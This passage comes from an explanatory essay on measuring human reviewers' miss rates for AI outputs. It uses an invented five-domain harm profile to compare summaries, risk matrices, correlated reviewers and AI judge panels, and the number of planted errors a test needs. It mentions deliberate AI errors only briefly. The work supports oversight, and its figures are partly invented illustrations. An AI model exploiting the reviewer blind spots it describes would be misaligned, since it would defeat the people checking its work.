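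There is also no agreed unit of harm. Gasiola and colleagues point out that money suits damage to property but not to free expression or the rule of law, and that the European Commission considered effects on fundamental rights impossible to express in money. Yet courts do put prices on some of these harms, and one awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad. The invented profile's harm units avoid currency, but assigning them still requires a difficult judgment about how much each harm should count.

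### A review aid that improves the average

Suppose the organisation buys a review aid, an AI tool (also invented) that highlights likely errors for its reviewers. It cuts the miss rate in letters from 5% to 1% and in software changes from 10% to 4%. In drug dosing, reviewers check less of the arithmetic themselves when the tool highlights nothing, and their miss rate rises from 30% to 40%. Such over-reliance is plausible, given how often participants in the heart-sound experiment followed bad advice. The miss rates for legal summaries and protocols stay the same.

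| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use-weighted average | 9.75% | 6.35% |
| Equal-weight average | 28% | 28% |
| Worst domain | 80% | 80% |
| Power mean, exponent 2, equal weights | 39.1% | 40.6% |
| Tail average, worst-overseen 5% of outputs | 40% | 48% |
| Expected harm, in units | 235.5 | 264.5 |

The use-weighted average falls by about a third, and missed serious errors fall by more than half, from 5.22 to 2.40 per 10,000 outputs. But expected harm rises by 12%, because the tool prevents 11 units of harm in letters and software and adds 40 in dosing.

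A company selling this tool could truthfully cite either of the first two figures as evidence that it narrows the gap between human and AI judgment. A sceptic could correctly reply that the equal-weight average and the worst-domain figure have not changed. Neither of those two summaries shows the tool's benefit or its damage, because in the average the gains of four and six points exactly cancel the loss of ten, and the worst-domain figure reflects only protocols.

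The power mean and the tail average do get worse, because they give extra weight to large gaps and the domain with the second-largest gap here also has high stakes. Neither measure includes harm. With use weights, the same power mean would fall from 13.3% to 12.9%. If the domain with a 30% miss rate had been suggestions for naming meeting rooms, the equal-weight power mean and the tail average would have worsened by the same amount.

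A claim about a review aid therefore needs a miss rate for each domain, with and without the tool. A real overall improvement can still be the wrong reason to buy it. The problem grows if managers turn the summary into a target. da Silva Vieira and colleagues observe that when gains in one part of an index can fully offset losses in another, the index can be raised with the least effort by improving whatever is easiest to improve, even if something more important gets worse. A team that had to lower its use-weighted average would start with letters.

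If the organisation switched the aid off for dosing, and reviewers there went back to their old habits, expected harm would fall to 224.5 units. Each percentage point of miss rate in dosing adds 4 units of expected harm, so the aid would still reduce harm overall if dosing misses rose by less than 2.75 points.

### Harm figures for rare catastrophes

The ranking of domains depends on the figure of 1,000 units of harm for a missed protocol error, which is a guess. Protocols contribute 0.08 times that figure, so they overtake dosing once it exceeds 1,500 units, only 50% above the guess. At 10,000 units, protocols would contribute 800 of a total of 955.5, or 84%.

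| Harm units per missed protocol error | Expected harm from protocols | Share of total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 8 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 34% |
| 1,500 | 120 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 84% |

An organisation can rarely learn from experience alone how much harm a missed error causes on average. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that the damage from an attack probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare catastrophes account for much of the expected harm. Harm from protocol errors could be distributed similarly. Suppose 99 in 100 missed errors waste materials, with a harm of 100 units each, and one in 100 causes an accident with a harm of 90,000. The average harm is about 1,000 units. An organisation that had investigated ten missed errors would have a 90% chance of having seen no accident, in which case it would enter 100 as the average.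 At the rates in the profile, ten missed errors would take about 1.25 million outputs of all kinds to accumulate.

Error rates have the same weakness. After 1,000 protocols with a true error rate of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that the model has made no serious errors. An analyst who entered the observed rate of zero would remove protocols from the total. Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies could do this on purpose, by collecting little data and treating harms they have not observed as impossible. They call this "risk hacking" and suggest requiring estimates under more than one interpretation of probability. For example, with no errors in 1,000 protocols, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.3%. An analyst could also report the total at that rate, which would put protocols at 240 units.

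Uncertainties also multiply. If the error rate and the harm figure for protocols are each known only to within a factor of three either way, and their errors are unrelated, the contribution of protocols is between about 17 and 380 units. If the same cautious or careless analyst chose both figures, they are likely to be wrong in the same direction, and the range widens to between about 9 and 720. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, although there is rarely a good reason to. Checking the assumption is laborious because any pair of estimates could be related. Five estimates form ten pairs, ten form 45, and the 20 in the invented profile form 190.

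The total is also a poor guide to the harm in any one period. In about 73% of batches of 10,000 outputs, no serious dosing or protocol error gets through, and the expected harm from everything else is only 35.5 units. The other batches contain at least one error with a harm of 500 or 1,000 units. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests that some decision-makers would rather know the chance that harm exceeds a set amount. The chance of missing at least one protocol error, for example, is about 8% in 10,000 outputs and almost 100% in a million, so the figure means little without the number of outputs it covers.

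### Error rates that move

Three of the four factors describe how people and the model behave now, and that behaviour can change. Suppose staff see that the model handles routine dosing orders well and start sending it difficult ones, such as doses for newborns. If the serious-error rate tripled as a result, expected harm from dosing would rise from 120 to 360 units, and the total would roughly double to 475.5. The reviewers' miss rates would stay the same, and so would every summary based only on those rates and the volume of work.

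An analyst can also underestimate the harm from a better model. If an update halved the number of serious dosing errors but left the ones hardest to spot, the miss rate might double to 60%, and expected harm would still be 120 units. An analyst who updated the error rate but kept last year's miss rate would report 60. A change of model is therefore a reason to measure both rates again. The formula also assumes that errors are accidental, since deliberate errors would be concentrated where they could do the most harm.

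### Ratings instead of numbers

Many organisations avoid guessing numbers by using a *risk matrix*, a table that assigns each risk a priority based on its ratings for frequency and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical matrices can unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also argued that the matrices' categories are no basis for dividing a budget, and that two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways.

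Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, illustrates the second problem with a fuel-leak example from Cox and colleagues. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the weekly spill would get the higher priority because each event is more severe, even though the smaller leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

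Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. The invented profile is such a case, because the domains with the most missed errors have the least harmful ones. Suppose an analyst rates each domain from 1 to 5 by its place in the order, then multiplies the ratings:

| Domain | Frequency rating | Severity rating | Product | Expected harm |
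|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letters | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Software changes | 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Legal summaries | 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Drug dosing | 2 | 4 | 8 | 120 |
| Laboratory protocols | 1 | 5 | 5 | 80 |

Legal summaries rank first, and protocols tie with letters, although protocols contribute 32 times as much harm. Krisper explains that such ratings give only an order, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. Here, going from 3 to 4 on the severity scale means a 25-fold increase in severity, while going from 4 to 5 means only a doubling.

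Krisper makes the same complaint about failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that multiplies ratings for severity, ease of detection and other factors. Krisper also objects that a good detection rating lowers the score without reducing the hazard. That objection is weaker for oversight, because an error that reviewers detect and stop does no harm. Expected harm also includes detection, but as a measured share of errors instead of a rating from 1 to 10.

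Defenders of matrices mostly reply that critics test bad ones. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that biased or inexperienced users can get misleading ratings. In a later post, Talbot objects that Cox's article contains only one table defining consequences, and that the table is poor. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends matrices for the modest task of screening issues, to decide which to treat first and which to set aside for now.

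Better design removes some of the errors. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) presents a framework in which the warning level never falls when an event becomes more certain or more severe. *Improving risk matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the frequency or severity by the same factor. To apply such scales to the invented profile, the analyst can round each domain's missed errors and harm per error to the nearest power of ten and add the exponents. Dosing and protocols then tie for first, software and legal summaries tie for second, and letters come last. The order is now right, but the analyst can't tell 120 units from 80.

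There is less evidence on how people use risk matrices than there is mathematical analysis of them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which a matrix did not always inform people better than a short text. Labelling the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped. A leaflet from the same group, the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, reports that people using a redesigned matrix answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly, which is still a lot of wrong answers for a tool meant to make comparison easy. The British government used a matrix of that shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. A 2024 review, *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part II*, concludes that existing evidence suggests matrices are unreliable.

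An organisation that has miss rates and at least rough harm figures has little reason to turn them into ratings before combining them. It would do better to multiply the numbers, show the range of results, and use the matrix only to start a discussion.

### Refusing to add small harms to large ones

Some people would still object to weighting by expected harm even if every number were exact. This method counts 500 missed errors in letters as equal to one missed dosing error, but to them no number of confusing letters seems as bad as a fatal overdose.

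The closest approach in European law is what Gasiola and colleagues call *severity-first* assessment. An assessor first judges how severe a harm could be, and considers its probability only if the severity exceeds a set threshold. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly works this way. The Act bans police use of live remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in each case. A pure calculation of expected risk could classify a practice with extremely severe but very unlikely effects as minimal risk.

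With a threshold of 500 units, the organisation would look only at dosing and protocols. These make up 200 of the 235.5 units, so leaving out the other domains hardly changes the overall assessment, but it does change which trades are permitted. Under expected harm, eliminating every missed error in letters, software and legal summaries would justify letting the dosing miss rate rise by almost nine points, whereas under the severity-first rule no improvement in those three domains could justify any rise.

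The order of the steps matters because an assessor who began with probability, and dropped the domains where fewer than 0.3% of outputs contain a serious error, would discard dosing and protocols, which account for 85% of the expected harm. But starting with severity can miss small harms that accumulate. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. A threshold also completely excludes domains just below it, such as one where errors do 499 units of harm.

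### Comparing profiles without agreed weights

People who disagree about harm can still agree on some comparisons. One profile *dominates* another if its miss rate is no higher in any domain and lower in at least one. With $W_k = N_k e_k h_k$ as the harm that errors in a domain could do, the difference in expected harm between profiles A and B is

$$H_A - H_B = \sum_k W_k\,(m_{A,k} - m_{B,k}).$$

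If A dominates B, no term in the sum is positive, so A's expected harm can't be higher than B's, whatever the stakes and error rates, as long as they are the same for both. B wouldn't rank ahead of A under any of the other summaries in the review-aid table either.

In real choices, one option rarely dominates the other. If two review teams were equally likely to be better in each of five independent domains, one would dominate the other only one time in 16. The review aid is typical because it helps in two domains and hurts in a third. The next step is to find the weights at which the answer changes.

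Often the answer is the same over a very wide range of harm estimates. For example, the replacement team from the discussion of masking misses 20% of protocol errors instead of 80%, but 7% of errors in letters instead of 5%. If a missed error in a letter counts as 1 unit of harm, switching to the new team adds 1 unit of harm in letters and removes 0.06 times the harm of a missed protocol error. The new team is therefore better as long as a missed protocol error is more than about 17 times as bad as a missed error in a letter. Experts who disagree about whether the right number is 300 or 30,000 can still agree that the new team is better.

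Da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe an interview method that fits this approach. Each participant gives every criterion a weight, and the analyst reports the lowest and highest weights for each criterion. A narrow range suggests that participants agree on how much the criterion matters. They also recommend reporting the range of ranks that each candidate gets under all defensible weights and methods. For two candidates, this means stating the conditions under which each ranks higher. For example, with the other figures unchanged, the review aid reduces harm if a missed dosing error does less than 137.5 units of harm and increases harm if it does more.

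A team can use the same calculation to decide which estimate to improve first. For each estimate, the team finds the value that would reverse the decision and asks whether the true value could plausibly be past that point. The table does this for the decision to use the aid in every domain.

| Estimate | Current value | Value at which the aid breaks even |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harm units per missed dosing error | 500 | 137.5 |
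| Harm units per missed software error | 10 | 42.2 |
| Serious dosing errors per 10,000 outputs | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Dosing miss rate with the aid | 40% | 32.75% |
| Harm units per missed protocol error | 1,000 | None |

The harm from a missed protocol error is the most speculative number in the profile, but it doesn't affect this decision because the aid doesn't change the oversight gap for protocols. There is therefore no need to spend months interviewing experts about laboratory accidents to refine the estimate for this decision.

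That number matters again for a different decision, though less than the earlier ranking of domains implies. Suppose the organisation can pay to lower the miss rate by a few points in either dosing or protocols, at the same cost per point. A point in dosing prevents 4 units of harm, and a point in protocols prevents a thousandth of the harm from one missed error. Protocols are the better investment only if a missed error there does more than 4,000 units of harm. Between 1,500 and 4,000 units, protocols cause more harm than dosing, but the money still prevents more harm in dosing. If the experts' estimates run from 300 to 3,000, the organisation can fund dosing without resolving their disagreement.

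The dosing miss rate is the estimate to improve for the aid. The decision would reverse if the miss rate with the aid were only about seven points lower, whereas the harm from a missed dosing error would have to be less than a third of its current estimate. If the organisation had tested reviewers on 100 planted dosing errors with the aid and 100 without it, the measured rise of 10 points in the miss rate would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the aid might have lowered the miss rate. With about 330 planted errors in each condition, the margin would shrink to roughly seven points, just enough to rule out the break-even rise of 2.75 points if the measured rise stayed at 10.

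## Blind spots that a profile can still hide

The 30% miss rate for drug dosing is itself an average. Suppose nine in ten serious dosing errors are in orders for adults, where reviewers miss 25%, and the rest are in orders for newborns, where they miss 75%. The overall rate would still be 30%, and the profile would hide the reviewers' blind spot for newborns. A profile separates one domain from another, but each row can hide as much as the average it replaced. It also omits how failures in different rows are related, and it has no row for work that nobody tested.

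### Opposite gaps in one domain

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found gaps in opposite directions within the single task of fact-checking. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained raters established which were accurate. The team then built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, without special skill in fact-checking, judged 75.1% correctly on their own and 80.6% by majority vote.

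A profile with one row for fact-checking would show the AI seven points ahead, and a manager might reasonably stop paying people to do the work. But the researchers also measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and calculating the share of usable runs that agreed. On 280 sentences, at most 62% of the usable runs agreed.

| Sentences | Number | AI correct | Majority of people correct |
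|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI unsure | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| AI confident | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The figures for the confident group can be calculated from the other two rows. The AI was about ten points better than people on those sentences and about eleven points worse on the rest. Sending people only the sentences the AI was unsure about raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

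Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Seeing this evidence helped them when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When Jain and colleagues showed the reasoning and verdict as well, people too often agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to report the results. Some participants in the 91.3% test had also practised in earlier rounds. Accuracy combines missed errors with false alarms, so readers can't tell from these figures how many false sentences each checker let through. The results still show that the better checker for a whole domain can be the worse one for an identifiable part of it.

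The results also changed with time. In a later round, individual raters, who had become more practised, were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, although the sentences and the AI were the same. Seeing the evidence no longer gave them a detectable advantage on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that bought such a review aid because of the first test would later be paying for help its reviewers no longer needed. Each row of a profile therefore needs a date, and a change in either the reviewers or the model can be a reason to retest.

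### Subgroups that nobody recorded

Researchers in medical imaging have studied a similar problem for longer, under the name *hidden stratification*. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a program that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Overall, the program scored a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it 87% of the time. This rose to 94% when the patient with the condition already had a chest drain and fell to 77% when they did not.

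The program was best at finding collapsed lungs in patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and worst at finding them in untreated patients, who were the ones in danger. Because 80% of the positive cases in the test had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on the easier group. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports the same pattern in another set of patients.

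Human reviewers also do worse on some kinds of cases. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, physicians working without AI missed 7.2% of obvious cases and 45.2% of subtle ones. Half the test cases were subtle, so the overall miss rate was 26.2%. If only one case in ten had been subtle, the same physicians would have missed 11%. A miss rate measured with planted errors also depends on the mix of errors, so planting mostly obvious ones will make a review team look better.

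A feature that makes a task harder for people may not make it harder for a machine. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* reports how often readers and a detection program missed cloudy areas in the lungs. When a medical device was visible in the X-ray, the readers' miss rate rose from 9.8% to 21.6%, while that of one version of the program fell from 3.3% to zero. Someone who looked for weak subgroups only in the program's results would not have learned that the readers did worse on X-rays with a visible device.

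Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways an organisation can look for such subgroups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label every test case, but this is slow and protects only against problems they think of. A reviewer can read the errors and look for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. This takes less work but can overlook rare subgroups. Finally, a program can group similar cases and flag the groups with many errors. In the pneumothorax data, one such method produced a high-error group in which 17% of cases had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. On X-rays of limbs, it did not separate the known subgroups usefully.

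Sorting results by whatever the database records is not enough. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this can't reveal failures caused by image features missing from clinical logs, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the categories available to developers may not match the failures that matter to patients. An organisation that tests its reviewers with planted errors knows exactly which ones they missed, so someone can read those errors together and look for what they have in common.

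### A figure that does not change

A miss rate that stays the same from one year to the next can be reassuring for the wrong reason. Reynolds illustrates this with three imaginary sets of 100 test items, each scored under two conditions. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the score on item $i$, with scores running from 0 to 1. The *net change* and the *instability*, which ignores the direction of each change, are

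$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i, \qquad \text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|.$$

| State | What happens to the 100 items | Net change | Instability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Nothing changes | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | Nothing changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.80 both times | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the items are 100 kinds of planted dosing error, and the organisation tests its reviewers before and after changing the ordering software. In state B, reviewers get better at catching half of the errors and worse at catching the other half. The dosing miss rate stays the same, but patients are worse off if the errors missed more often are the dangerous ones. In state C, reviewers miss ten kinds of error 80% of the time in both tests. If they caught everything else, the dosing row would show 8% both times, and a manager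 would see a good, steady result.

Something like State B occurred in the tests of AI models with irrelevant text, where gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of made-up words in front of exam questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 78% of the questions in one broad exam correctly, with or without the extra text. But on the tenth of questions that suffered most, accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 percentage points, after a correction for chance. The affected questions also differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models' changes in accuracy on that exam was zero. If automatic checkers behave similarly, an organisation can't use the places where its old checker was unreliable to predict where the replacement will be.

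Measuring instability would expose state B, but not state C, which differs from state A only in how bad some results are. Reynolds confirmed this with simulated data in which the same items did equally badly under both conditions. The estimated deterioration was close to zero for the tenth of items that worsened most, while the expected loss on the riskiest tenth was about 0.79. The organisation therefore has to keep the result for each planted error, or at least each kind of error, and check both how often reviewers miss it and whether that has changed. No later analysis could identify the organisation's state from the two domain averages alone.

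### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Organisations often respond to a high miss rate by adding a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. If reviewers A and B miss errors with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$\Pr[\text{both miss}] = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of serious errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.4375, or about 0.44, the figure is

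$$0.01 + 0.4375 \times 0.09 = 4.9\%.$$

The second reviewer would catch about half of the errors that the first one missed, not the nine in ten that an organisation would expect if it assumed independence.

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose this correlation because it makes nine reviewers worth two. The *effective number* of reviewers is the number of independent ones whose average verdict would be equally reliable:

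$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.4375} = 2.$$

As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$, so even an unlimited number of reviewers with this correlation would count as fewer than 2.3.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Some of the items were ambiguous even to people, but Kohli found a similar effective number of independent judges when models had to choose the better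 of two answers.

Choosing more accurate judges doesn't necessarily make a panel more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies, each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A panel of six leading models was worth 1.88 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 90.0% of the time. Adding five weaker models raised these figures to 3.83 and 91.5%. Yet the majority vote of the three models from different companies was more accurate than that of either larger panel, at 93.3%.

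These figures describe AI judges, and two pharmacists might share more or fewer of their errors. Suppose the organisation in the invented profile adds a second dosing reviewer who also misses 30% of serious errors. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, the combined miss rate would fall to 9%, and expected harm from dosing would fall from 120 to 36 units. At a correlation of 0.44, the combined rate would be about 18% and the expected harm about 73 units. If each reviewer were tested separately, the profile would show a 30% miss rate for both, and readers couldn't tell from it which combined rate to expect.

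Testing reviewers in pairs gives the right answer for two reviewers but not for larger panels. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models with the same 10% miss rate and the same correlation between reviewers. One assumes that some errors are invisible to every reviewer, and the other assumes that errors range smoothly from easy to hard.

| Reviewers | All miss, if some errors are invisible | All miss, if errors vary in difficulty |
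|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

More reviewers keep helping if errors merely vary in difficulty. But if some errors are invisible to everyone, a third reviewer is almost a waste of money, and the organisation needs a different kind of check, such as a program that recalculates every dose. To begin to distinguish these cases, at least three people must examine the same planted errors. Confirming that a small share of errors is invisible to everyone would take a much larger test.

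### Failures in several domains at once

A profile cannot show dependence between domains, because such dependence changes none of the miss rates. Only dependence between reviewers of the same output changes that domain's miss rate.

Suppose that review of dosing and review of software each have a 10% chance of lapsing in any given month, and that each lapse does 100 units of harm. The table compares independent lapses with lapses that have a correlation of 0.44.

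| Outcome in a month | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---:|---:|
| No lapse | 81% | about 85% |
| One lapse | 18% | about 10% |
| Both lapse | 1% | about 5% |
| Expected harm, in units | 20 | 20 |

The expected harm is the same because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whether or not the parts are related. With correlated lapses, the organisation has more months without a lapse, but also about five times as many months in which both domains fail. This makes no difference if it can absorb the harm from each lapse separately, but it matters a great deal if one small team handles every incident, because a second lapse may do more than 100 units of harm while the team is busy with the first. If it does, the harms no longer just add up, and the expected harm rises too.

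A shared review tool is a likely cause of such dependence. If reviewers in all five domains rely on one tool that fails in one month out of ten, oversight could lapse in every domain in that month. Five independent tools with the same failure rate would all fail in the same month only once in 100,000 months. A short note beside the profile could list which domains share reviewers, tools or an underlying AI model. If a supplier won't disclose what its tool is built from, the organisation should not assume that the tool is independent of the others. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply a similar rule to audits, capping an auditor's grade for technological independence at 1 out of 3 when that information is missing.

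### Domains with no row

Staff find new uses for a general-purpose model faster than anyone can test reviewers on them. Untested uses have no measured miss rate, so every summary calculated from the profile leaves them out. An average over five tested domains is the same whether the organisation uses its model for only those five kinds of work or for fifty.

There is a good case for treating an unknown gap as large. If untested domains count as zero or are left out, an organisation can improve its figures by not testing the work it is worried about. Untested domains may also have larger gaps than tested ones, because the work that is hardest to check is often the hardest to test. Testing oversight of laboratory protocols, for instance, requires experts both to plant the errors and to look for them. Filling an untested domain's row with the average of the tested domains would assume that its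 gap is no larger than average.

Entering a miss rate of 100% for everything untested would make some summaries useless. The worst-domain figure would be 100% for almost any organisation, and a trivial untested use would hide the 80% miss rate measured for protocols. Readers could also mistake an invented 100% for a measurement once someone copied it into another report.

A better approach is to mark the gap as unknown and calculate the most harm it could do. Suppose staff start translating notices with the model, at a rate of 200 for every 10,000 outputs in the profile. If one translation in 100 contains a serious error and each missed error does 10 units of harm, the translations would add only 20 units to the existing 235.5 even if reviewers missed every error, so testing can wait. If the translations are dosing instructions and each missed error does 500 units of harm, the maximum rises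 to 1,000 units, and nobody should rely on the reviewers until someone has tested them. The error rate and harm figures are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse either conclusion.

Even a small test is valuable when an organisation knows nothing about its reviewers' miss rate. If the reviewers catch all of ten planted errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that they miss less than about 26% of errors, as long as the planted errors resemble real ones.

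A profile can omit domains that nobody has thought of. The organisation can look for them by sampling its usage logs and counting the outputs that fit none of the existing rows. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that each record behind an audit should state whether the observation was completed, which cases it was drawn from, and what was excluded and why. A gap profile would benefit from the same three statements, because readers could then tell a domain with no known problems from one that nobody examined.

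### How finely to divide the work

Dividing domains more finely exposes hidden subgroups, but it leaves fewer test cases in each. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* had fewer than 300 positive cases in 25 of its 29 subgroups, even though it calculated results for 45,602 women. In one subgroup with 35 positive cases, screening with AI found 5.7 percentage points fewer cancers than screening by people alone, with an interval from 14.3 points fewer to no difference. Such a result may justify another test, but it isn't enough to settle much by itself.

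The smaller the difference an organisation wants to find between subgroups, the more planted errors it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 15 planted errors in each group if the miss rates are 25% and 75%, as in the example of adults and newborns, and about 330 if they are 25% and 35%. Small tests on many subgroups can therefore find severe blind spots, but they can't reliably rank subgroups with similar miss rates. As with a worst domain, a subgroup that looks bad in such a test needs a retest with new errors.

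Differences in stakes and in how work can be checked are good reasons to give a kind of work its own permanent row, and they are already why dosing and protocols are separate. Another good reason is that the organisation could restrict one kind of work without the other, because a separate figure is most useful when someone can act on it separately.

Orders for newborns should have their own row on all three grounds. An overdose is more dangerous to a newborn, specialist pharmacists can check the orders, and the ordering software records the patient's age, so it can block the model from handling them. Sentences on which the AI fact-checker reported low confidence are also a useful category, because the confidence is available before anyone decides who should check them. Subtle errors can't form a category of work to restrict, because nobody knows in advance which outputs contain them. The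 organisation can still plant subtle and obvious errors in fixed proportions and report both miss rates within the row, so that next year's figure doesn't improve just because someone planted easier errors.

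## From a gap profile to a deployment decision

An organisation with a gap profile can release the model for every kind of work, release it only in some domains, release it with stronger review, or delay release. Lonkar proposes four similar levels for software that reads financial documents: research only, outputs that a person verifies, automation of a few low-risk fields, and full automation. Even full automation covers only a defined set of documents, fields and later actions.

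The organisation can use a delay to run the model in what Lonkar calls shadow mode, where nobody acts on its outputs. The organisation can then measure how often the model makes serious errors while those errors can't do harm.

One way to choose among the options has three steps:

1. Before anyone sees test results, set a limit on the harm the organisation will accept from each critical domain.
2. Test the reviewers in each domain, and let the domain pass only if the upper confidence bound of the miss rate is within the limit.
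3. Compare the options that pass by a composite, such as expected harm.

The order matters because any weighted average can favour the option that does worse in a critical domain.

### From a harm limit to a miss rate

Suppose the organisation in the invented profile treats all five domains as critical and will accept at most 40 harm units from each per 10,000 outputs. If reviewers missed every serious error, domain $k$ would do $W_k = N_k e_k h_k$ units of harm. With $L$ as the limit, the highest miss rate the organisation can accept is

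$$m_k^{\max} = \frac{L}{W_k}.$$

| Domain | Harm if reviewers missed everything | Highest acceptable miss rate | Miss rate in the profile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Letters | 50 | 80% | 5% |
| Software changes | 150 | 27% | 10% |
| Legal summaries | 120 | 33% | 15% |
| Drug dosing | 400 | 10% | 30% |
| Laboratory protocols | 100 | 40% | 80% |

Drug dosing and laboratory protocols fail. Withholding them removes 5% of the outputs and 85% of the expected harm, leaving 35.5 units.

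A limit on a domain's total harm has a weakness when the domain is small. Suppose the organisation gave orders for newborns their own row and their own limit of 40 units. Newborns account for a tenth of serious dosing errors in the earlier example, and reviewers miss 75% of them, so the expected harm is

$$0.08 \times 0.75 \times 500 = 30 \text{ units}.$$

Newborn orders would pass only because there are few of them, even though reviewers miss three in four of their serious errors. The organisation should therefore split the dosing limit when it splits the dosing domain, and also limit the expected harm from a single output. A limit of 0.1 units per output would permit a miss rate of up to 10% in both dosing and protocols. It would have no effect in the other three domains, where even an unreviewed output does less than 0.1 units of expected harm.

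### How many planted errors a claim needs

A measured miss rate below the limit is weak evidence if it comes from a small test. The usual safeguard is a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the highest miss rate that the test result doesn't rule out at that level. If reviewers miss none of $n$ independent planted errors, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, so the number of errors needed to support a limit $\eta$ is

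$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - \eta)}.$$

For small limits this is close to $3/\eta$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Limit on the miss rate | Planted errors, if reviewers miss none | Planted errors, if reviewers miss one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If reviewers catch all of about 300 planted errors, the result supports a miss rate below 1%. If one output in 20 contains a planted error, they have to read about 6,000 outputs to encounter 300.

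Good reviewers will often fail such a test. A team that misses 0.5% of serious errors, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 planted errors. To give that team an 80% chance of passing, the organisation would need to plant nearly 2,000 errors and allow about a dozen misses.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent. Lonkar warns against treating pages of one bank statement as independent, and the same caution applies to errors checked by the same reviewer. Suppose ten reviewers each examine 30 planted errors, and misses by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.05. The 300 errors then carry about as much information as 122 independent ones, so a perfect score would support a limit of roughly 2.4% instead of 1%.

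The limits in the invented profile are much looser because serious errors are rare and they apply to the harm that remains after review. The table shows invented test results that match the profile's miss rates.

| Domain | Highest acceptable miss rate | Errors missed in the test | One-sided 95% bound | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Letters | 80% | 1 of 20 | at most 22% | Pass |
| Software changes | 27% | 5 of 50 | at most 20% | Pass |
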